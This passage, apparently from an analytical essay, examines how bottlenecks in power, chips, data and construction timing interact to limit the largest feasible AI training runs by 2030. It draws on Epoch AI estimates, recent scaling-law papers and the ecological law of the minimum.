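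The same mismatch can make a forecast of the largest run too high. If a forecaster takes the largest holding of each input, a run on 20 million H100-equivalents seems possible, but neither firm can use more than 10 million. Epoch AI's model carries this risk because it estimated the share of the world's chips that one developer could use for a run and applied the same share to power. This assumption is optimistic but reasonable, since firms usually plan power and chips together and A could rent chips from B.

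Unevenness also matters within a single run. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with a 150-megawatt power supply and 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. In a large run the chips work in step, so a few slow ones delay the rest. The electrical panels serve different mixtures of equipment, and the part of the supply with the least spare capacity limits how far Meta can raise the power of every chip in the run.

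Suppose one hall out of ten has 20% less power per chip and its chips run 14% slower as a result. If every hall has the same amount of work, the whole run slows by 14%, even though total power is only 2% short. A local shortage does more damage here than in Berck and Helfand's uneven field, where a dry patch yields less grain but doesn't reduce the yield of the wet one.

### Parts that arrive at different times

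In Kooijman's synthesizing unit, growth is slower than the minimum rule predicts because one molecule has to wait for another. A data centre likewise can't open until its chips, transformers, cooling equipment and grid connection are all in place. Suppose each has an even chance of arriving on time or six months late, independently of the others. Each is three months late on average, but the site is 5.6 months late on average, because it opens on time only if all four parts arrive on time. A forecast based on the average date for each part would be more than two months too early on average.

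Real construction times vary widely. Epoch AI reports that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while data centres of that size typically take one to two years. It also reports that Meta's larger Hyperion site will probably take four to five years.

A developer can order parts early and store them, much as algae store phosphate. But computing power per dollar has been doubling about every two years, by Epoch AI's estimate, so chips lose about 16% of their value during six months in a warehouse. Delays also matter less when they are short compared with the forecast period, so a few months make little difference to what is feasible by 2030 unless the site would otherwise have opened just in time.

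### The data ceiling at different model sizes

Epoch AI's data ceiling depends more than its other three ceilings on a choice developers can change, the number of training tokens per parameter. Epoch assumed 20, but a developer could train a larger model on the same text. With 400 trillion tokens, 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 20 trillion parameters and a training run of 4.8e28 FLOP. Five tokens per parameter gives 80 trillion parameters and 1.9e29 FLOP, which raises the ceiling fourfold with the same data.

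The larger run is less efficient, because the same computation would achieve more with a smaller model and more text. Researchers measure this by the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for the formula

loss = L₀ + c/N^(1/3) + d/D^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, L₀ is a floor that no model can beat, and c and d are constants. If 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio, the last two terms are equal there. Moving to 5 tokens per parameter with the same computation doubles N and halves D. The model term then falls by 21% and the data term rises by 26%, so the loss above the floor rises by 2.7%.

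At the best ratio, the loss above the floor falls only with the sixth root of computation, so a 2.7% higher loss is equivalent to wasting about 15% of the run. The table shows the same calculation for other ratios, all with 400 trillion tokens. The last column gives the size of a run at the best ratio that would reach the same loss.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters (trillions) | Run (FLOP) | Share wasted | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) |
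|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.8e28 | 0% | 4.8e28 |
| 10 | 40 | 9.6e28 | 4% | 9.2e28 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.9e29 | 15% | 1.6e29 |
| 1 | 400 | 9.6e29 | 51% | 4.7e29 |

Even an infinitely large model would leave the data term unchanged, so by this formula a run on 400 trillion tokens can never match an efficient run larger than 3.1e30 FLOP, which is 64 times the ceiling in the first row. Data is still essential, but the ceiling is much less strict than it appears when given as a single number.

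Other research also suggests that a modest change in the ratio wastes relatively little computation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to an earlier group's training runs, and their constants imply about 11% waste at 5 tokens per parameter. They also trained two models on 500 million tokens of text, using 2e19 FLOP for each. A model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes over the text, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.4, while one with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes, had 17.7. When text is scarce, a larger model can therefore be a better use of computation than more passes over the text.

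The best ratio of tokens to parameters is uncertain. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing model size and data together lowers the loss more than formulas like Liu and Gore's allow, which is a synergistic response. They report that the best ratios given by their formula and the standard one can differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest runs. If the best ratio were 60 instead of 20, training at 5 tokens per parameter would waste about 39% of the computation. A model with 80 trillion parameters would also be thousands of times larger than the models in these experiments, so all these estimates of wasted computation are long extrapolations.

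Training on the same text twice can also raise the ceiling. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token's second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token. Two passes over 400 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, also give a run of 1.9e29 FLOP. By Liu and Gore's formula, the repetition would waste at most about 7% of the computation, less than half as much as moving to 5 tokens per parameter. The gain applies only if all 400 trillion tokens are different, and Epoch's estimates already count some repetition.

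Chai and Xiong found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after a model has read the dataset four or five times. Epoch AI illustrated its highest data estimate with ten readings, all counted at full value. By Chai and Xiong's measure, ten readings are worth at most 5.5 fresh datasets of the same size, which would lower the corresponding ceiling on training FLOP by a factor of at least 3.3.

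Better training methods could instead raise the data ceiling. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) kept large models from overfitting by penalising large parameter values much more heavily than usual, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that with unlimited computation their best method would match the standard one trained on 5.17 times as much text. The same gain at 400 trillion tokens would raise the ceiling 27-fold, to 1.3e30 FLOP. But their experiments mainly used 200 million tokens, two million times fewer than that.

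### Chips in place of power

Extra chips can partly make up for a shortage of power, because a chip that runs below its maximum power does more work per watt. Meta's planners used this when they decided how many chips to install. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that, with a fixed supply of power, total output is highest when each chip is limited to about 80% of its maximum power. Installing more chips and lowering the limit further would reduce total output, partly because each chip needs networking and other equipment that uses power however slowly the chip runs.

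In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how much training slows when chips get less power. They work at Emerald AI, which has a commercial interest in making data centres' power use flexible. In 131 training runs on up to 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips, they varied the power limit from 200 to 700 watts per chip. Speed always fell by a smaller percentage than power. On average, a 20% cut in power would reduce speed by 7% to 18%, depending on the model and the type of training. Lowering the power limit slows the chips' arithmetic but hardly affects their memory, so runs that spend more time moving data slow down less.

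If power were the only limiting input, 1% less power would mean 1% less output, a limitation coefficient of 1. These results imply a coefficient of about 0.7 for the typical run that trained a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token) from scratch, and about 0.8 for the typical run with a conventional model. More chips would therefore have increased output too, even with no more power to run them.

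The benefit is small, however. With a coefficient of 0.7, cutting power per chip by 20% slows each chip by 14%. The saved power could run 25% more chips, which would raise total output by about 7.5%. If each chip also needed a fixed amount of power for other equipment, equal to 30% of the chip's maximum power, the gain would be less than 2%.

The gains also diminish because a chip can alternate between two power levels and achieve their average speed for their average power, as *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) assumes. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama's theory of cells uses the same argument. Most training runs also have little spare power, because training already uses nearly all the power that operators set aside for it, as *Lit Silicon* (2025) points out.

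A developer short of power gains much more from newer chips than from additional ones. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 does twice as much work per watt as the H100, so a developer with a fixed power supply could double its output by replacing H100s with GB200s. But in its forecast, Epoch already assumes a fourfold improvement in efficiency by 2030.

### Above and below the lowest ceiling

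When one input can partly replace another, the largest feasible run can exceed the lowest ceiling. Suppose the data ceiling is 4.8e28 FLOP and the power ceiling is 2.3e29 FLOP, so that a single-bottleneck estimate would be 4.8e28. A developer who trained at 5 tokens per parameter could match the performance of an efficient run of 1.6e29 FLOP, more than three times that estimate. This doesn't affect Epoch's headline figure, because data is not the lowest ceiling in its central case. It matters at the low end of the range, where data would otherwise seem to be the limit.

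When losses from different bottlenecks add up, the largest feasible run can be smaller than the limit calculated for any one of them. Suppose a run's arithmetic would take six months on its own, and so would its communication. If the chips have to stop whenever they communicate, the run takes twelve months, although each bottleneck considered separately would allow six. Engineers avoid much of this delay by running arithmetic and communication at the same time, and Epoch's assumption that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed already accounts for some of the loss. It doesn't account for mismatched holdings of power and chips, or for data center halls that open late because one part is missing.

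When two ceilings are close together, raising only one gains little. Epoch's central estimates are about 2e29 FLOP for power and 9e29 for chips, so they are still fairly far apart. The table shows how the lower of the two changes as the supplies change.

| Power supply | Chip supply | Lower ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | Central estimate | 2e29 |
| Central estimate | Doubled | 2e29 |
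| Doubled | Central estimate | 4e29 |
| 4.5 times as much | Central estimate | 9e29 |
| 10 times as much | Central estimate | 9e29 |
| 10 times as much | Doubled | 1.8e30 |

Relieving the power constraint alone could therefore make the largest run 4.5 times as large, which is only about 13 months of growth at the trend of fourfold a year. Beyond that size, doubling either input alone would not make the run any larger, just as adding only nitrogen or only phosphorus would not help a field equally short of both.

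The gain could also be much smaller, because both estimates are uncertain. If Epoch's ranges are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in four chance that chips, not power, will have the lower ceiling, and then more power would not help. A government that spent only on power plants to enable larger training runs would therefore be taking a risk, as would one that restricted only power to limit them.

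### The case for estimating one bottleneck at a time

Estimates based on one bottleneck have the advantage of simplicity. Gorban and colleagues recommend the law of the minimum as a first model of any system with many factors. A modeller starts with the factors that are probably limiting and adds others only with sufficient reason. An estimate with four ceilings is easy to check, and a reader who disagrees about power can change that number alone. A model with interactions needs a value for the strength of each interaction, and nobody has good measurements for most of them.

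Training is also impossible without each of the main inputs. More text can't replace electricity, and measurements from Meta and Emerald AI suggest that extra chips can make up for only a small shortage of power. Correcting for that trade-off would change the power ceiling by less than 10%, while the top of Epoch's range for a training run powered from several sites is 100 times the bottom. Better estimates of power growth would therefore improve the forecast far more than a better formula for combining power with chips.

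A training run that starts in a few months has to use chips and power connections that are already in place or nearly ready, so the scarcer of the two sets its size. Developers have more time to adjust for a run in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for the delivery of equipment, so a developer and its suppliers could still respond to a shortage they noticed in 2027.

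The minimum rule's record in biology is a weaker argument because it concerns plants and algae, but it shows that a crude rule can be useful even where inputs interact. The rule described wheat short of water and nitrogen well, and it usually identified the limiting nutrient in seawater. It was much worse at predicting how much the algae would grow, which matters here because a forecast of the largest training run is also a prediction of an amount.

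These points favour keeping the separate ceilings for power and chips but dropping the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The trade-off between text and model size is large, several groups have measured it, and including it would add only one variable to the forecasting model. Forecasters should also be more careful about calling the lowest ceiling "feasible", since mismatches and delays can only lower it.

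### Tests for training runs

Prices could help show whether one input or several limit growth. If power is the only limit, sites with power should become more expensive while chips become cheaper and easier to get. If both prices rise well above the cost of production, both inputs are probably scarce somewhere. This test can't show whether the same developers lack both, and long contracts can hide a shortage for years. It would be more precise to measure how much one developer would pay for 1% more power with its chips unchanged, and for 1% more chips with its power unchanged. Each amount, divided by the value to that developer of 1% more computation, is its limitation coefficient for that input.

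Unfinished or idle data centres would be more informative, because they show which part is missing. An analyst could record what each site running below full capacity lacks and how long it has lacked it.

| What idle sites lack | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all lack power | Power is the single bottleneck |
| Some lack power and others lack chips | Firms have different bottlenecks |
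| The same site lacks power, then chips, then power again | Parts arrive at different times |
| Few sites are idle, but all inputs are expensive | Developers have balanced their spending |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. Balanced spending would look like co-limitation even if each chip strictly needed its full share of power. An unexpected power cut to one region by a grid operator would help distinguish balanced spending from true co-limitation. Under a strict minimum rule, output there would fall in proportion to the power, at least until developers could move their chips.

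A small factorial experiment could test the trade-off between chips and power. A laboratory could run the same training job on 16 chips and on 24, with each set sharing either 6.4 or 9.6 kilowatts. The power per chip would range from 267 to 600 watts, within the limits that Colangelo and colleagues used. The laboratory could then compare the effects of adding chips and adding power. Under a strict minimum rule, at most one of these changes would raise output by itself. If each does, the job shows independent co-limitation, and the size of the two responses would show how much power the extra chips can replace. For the results to apply to a whole data centre, the 6.4 and 9.6 kilowatts would have to include the power for cooling and networking.
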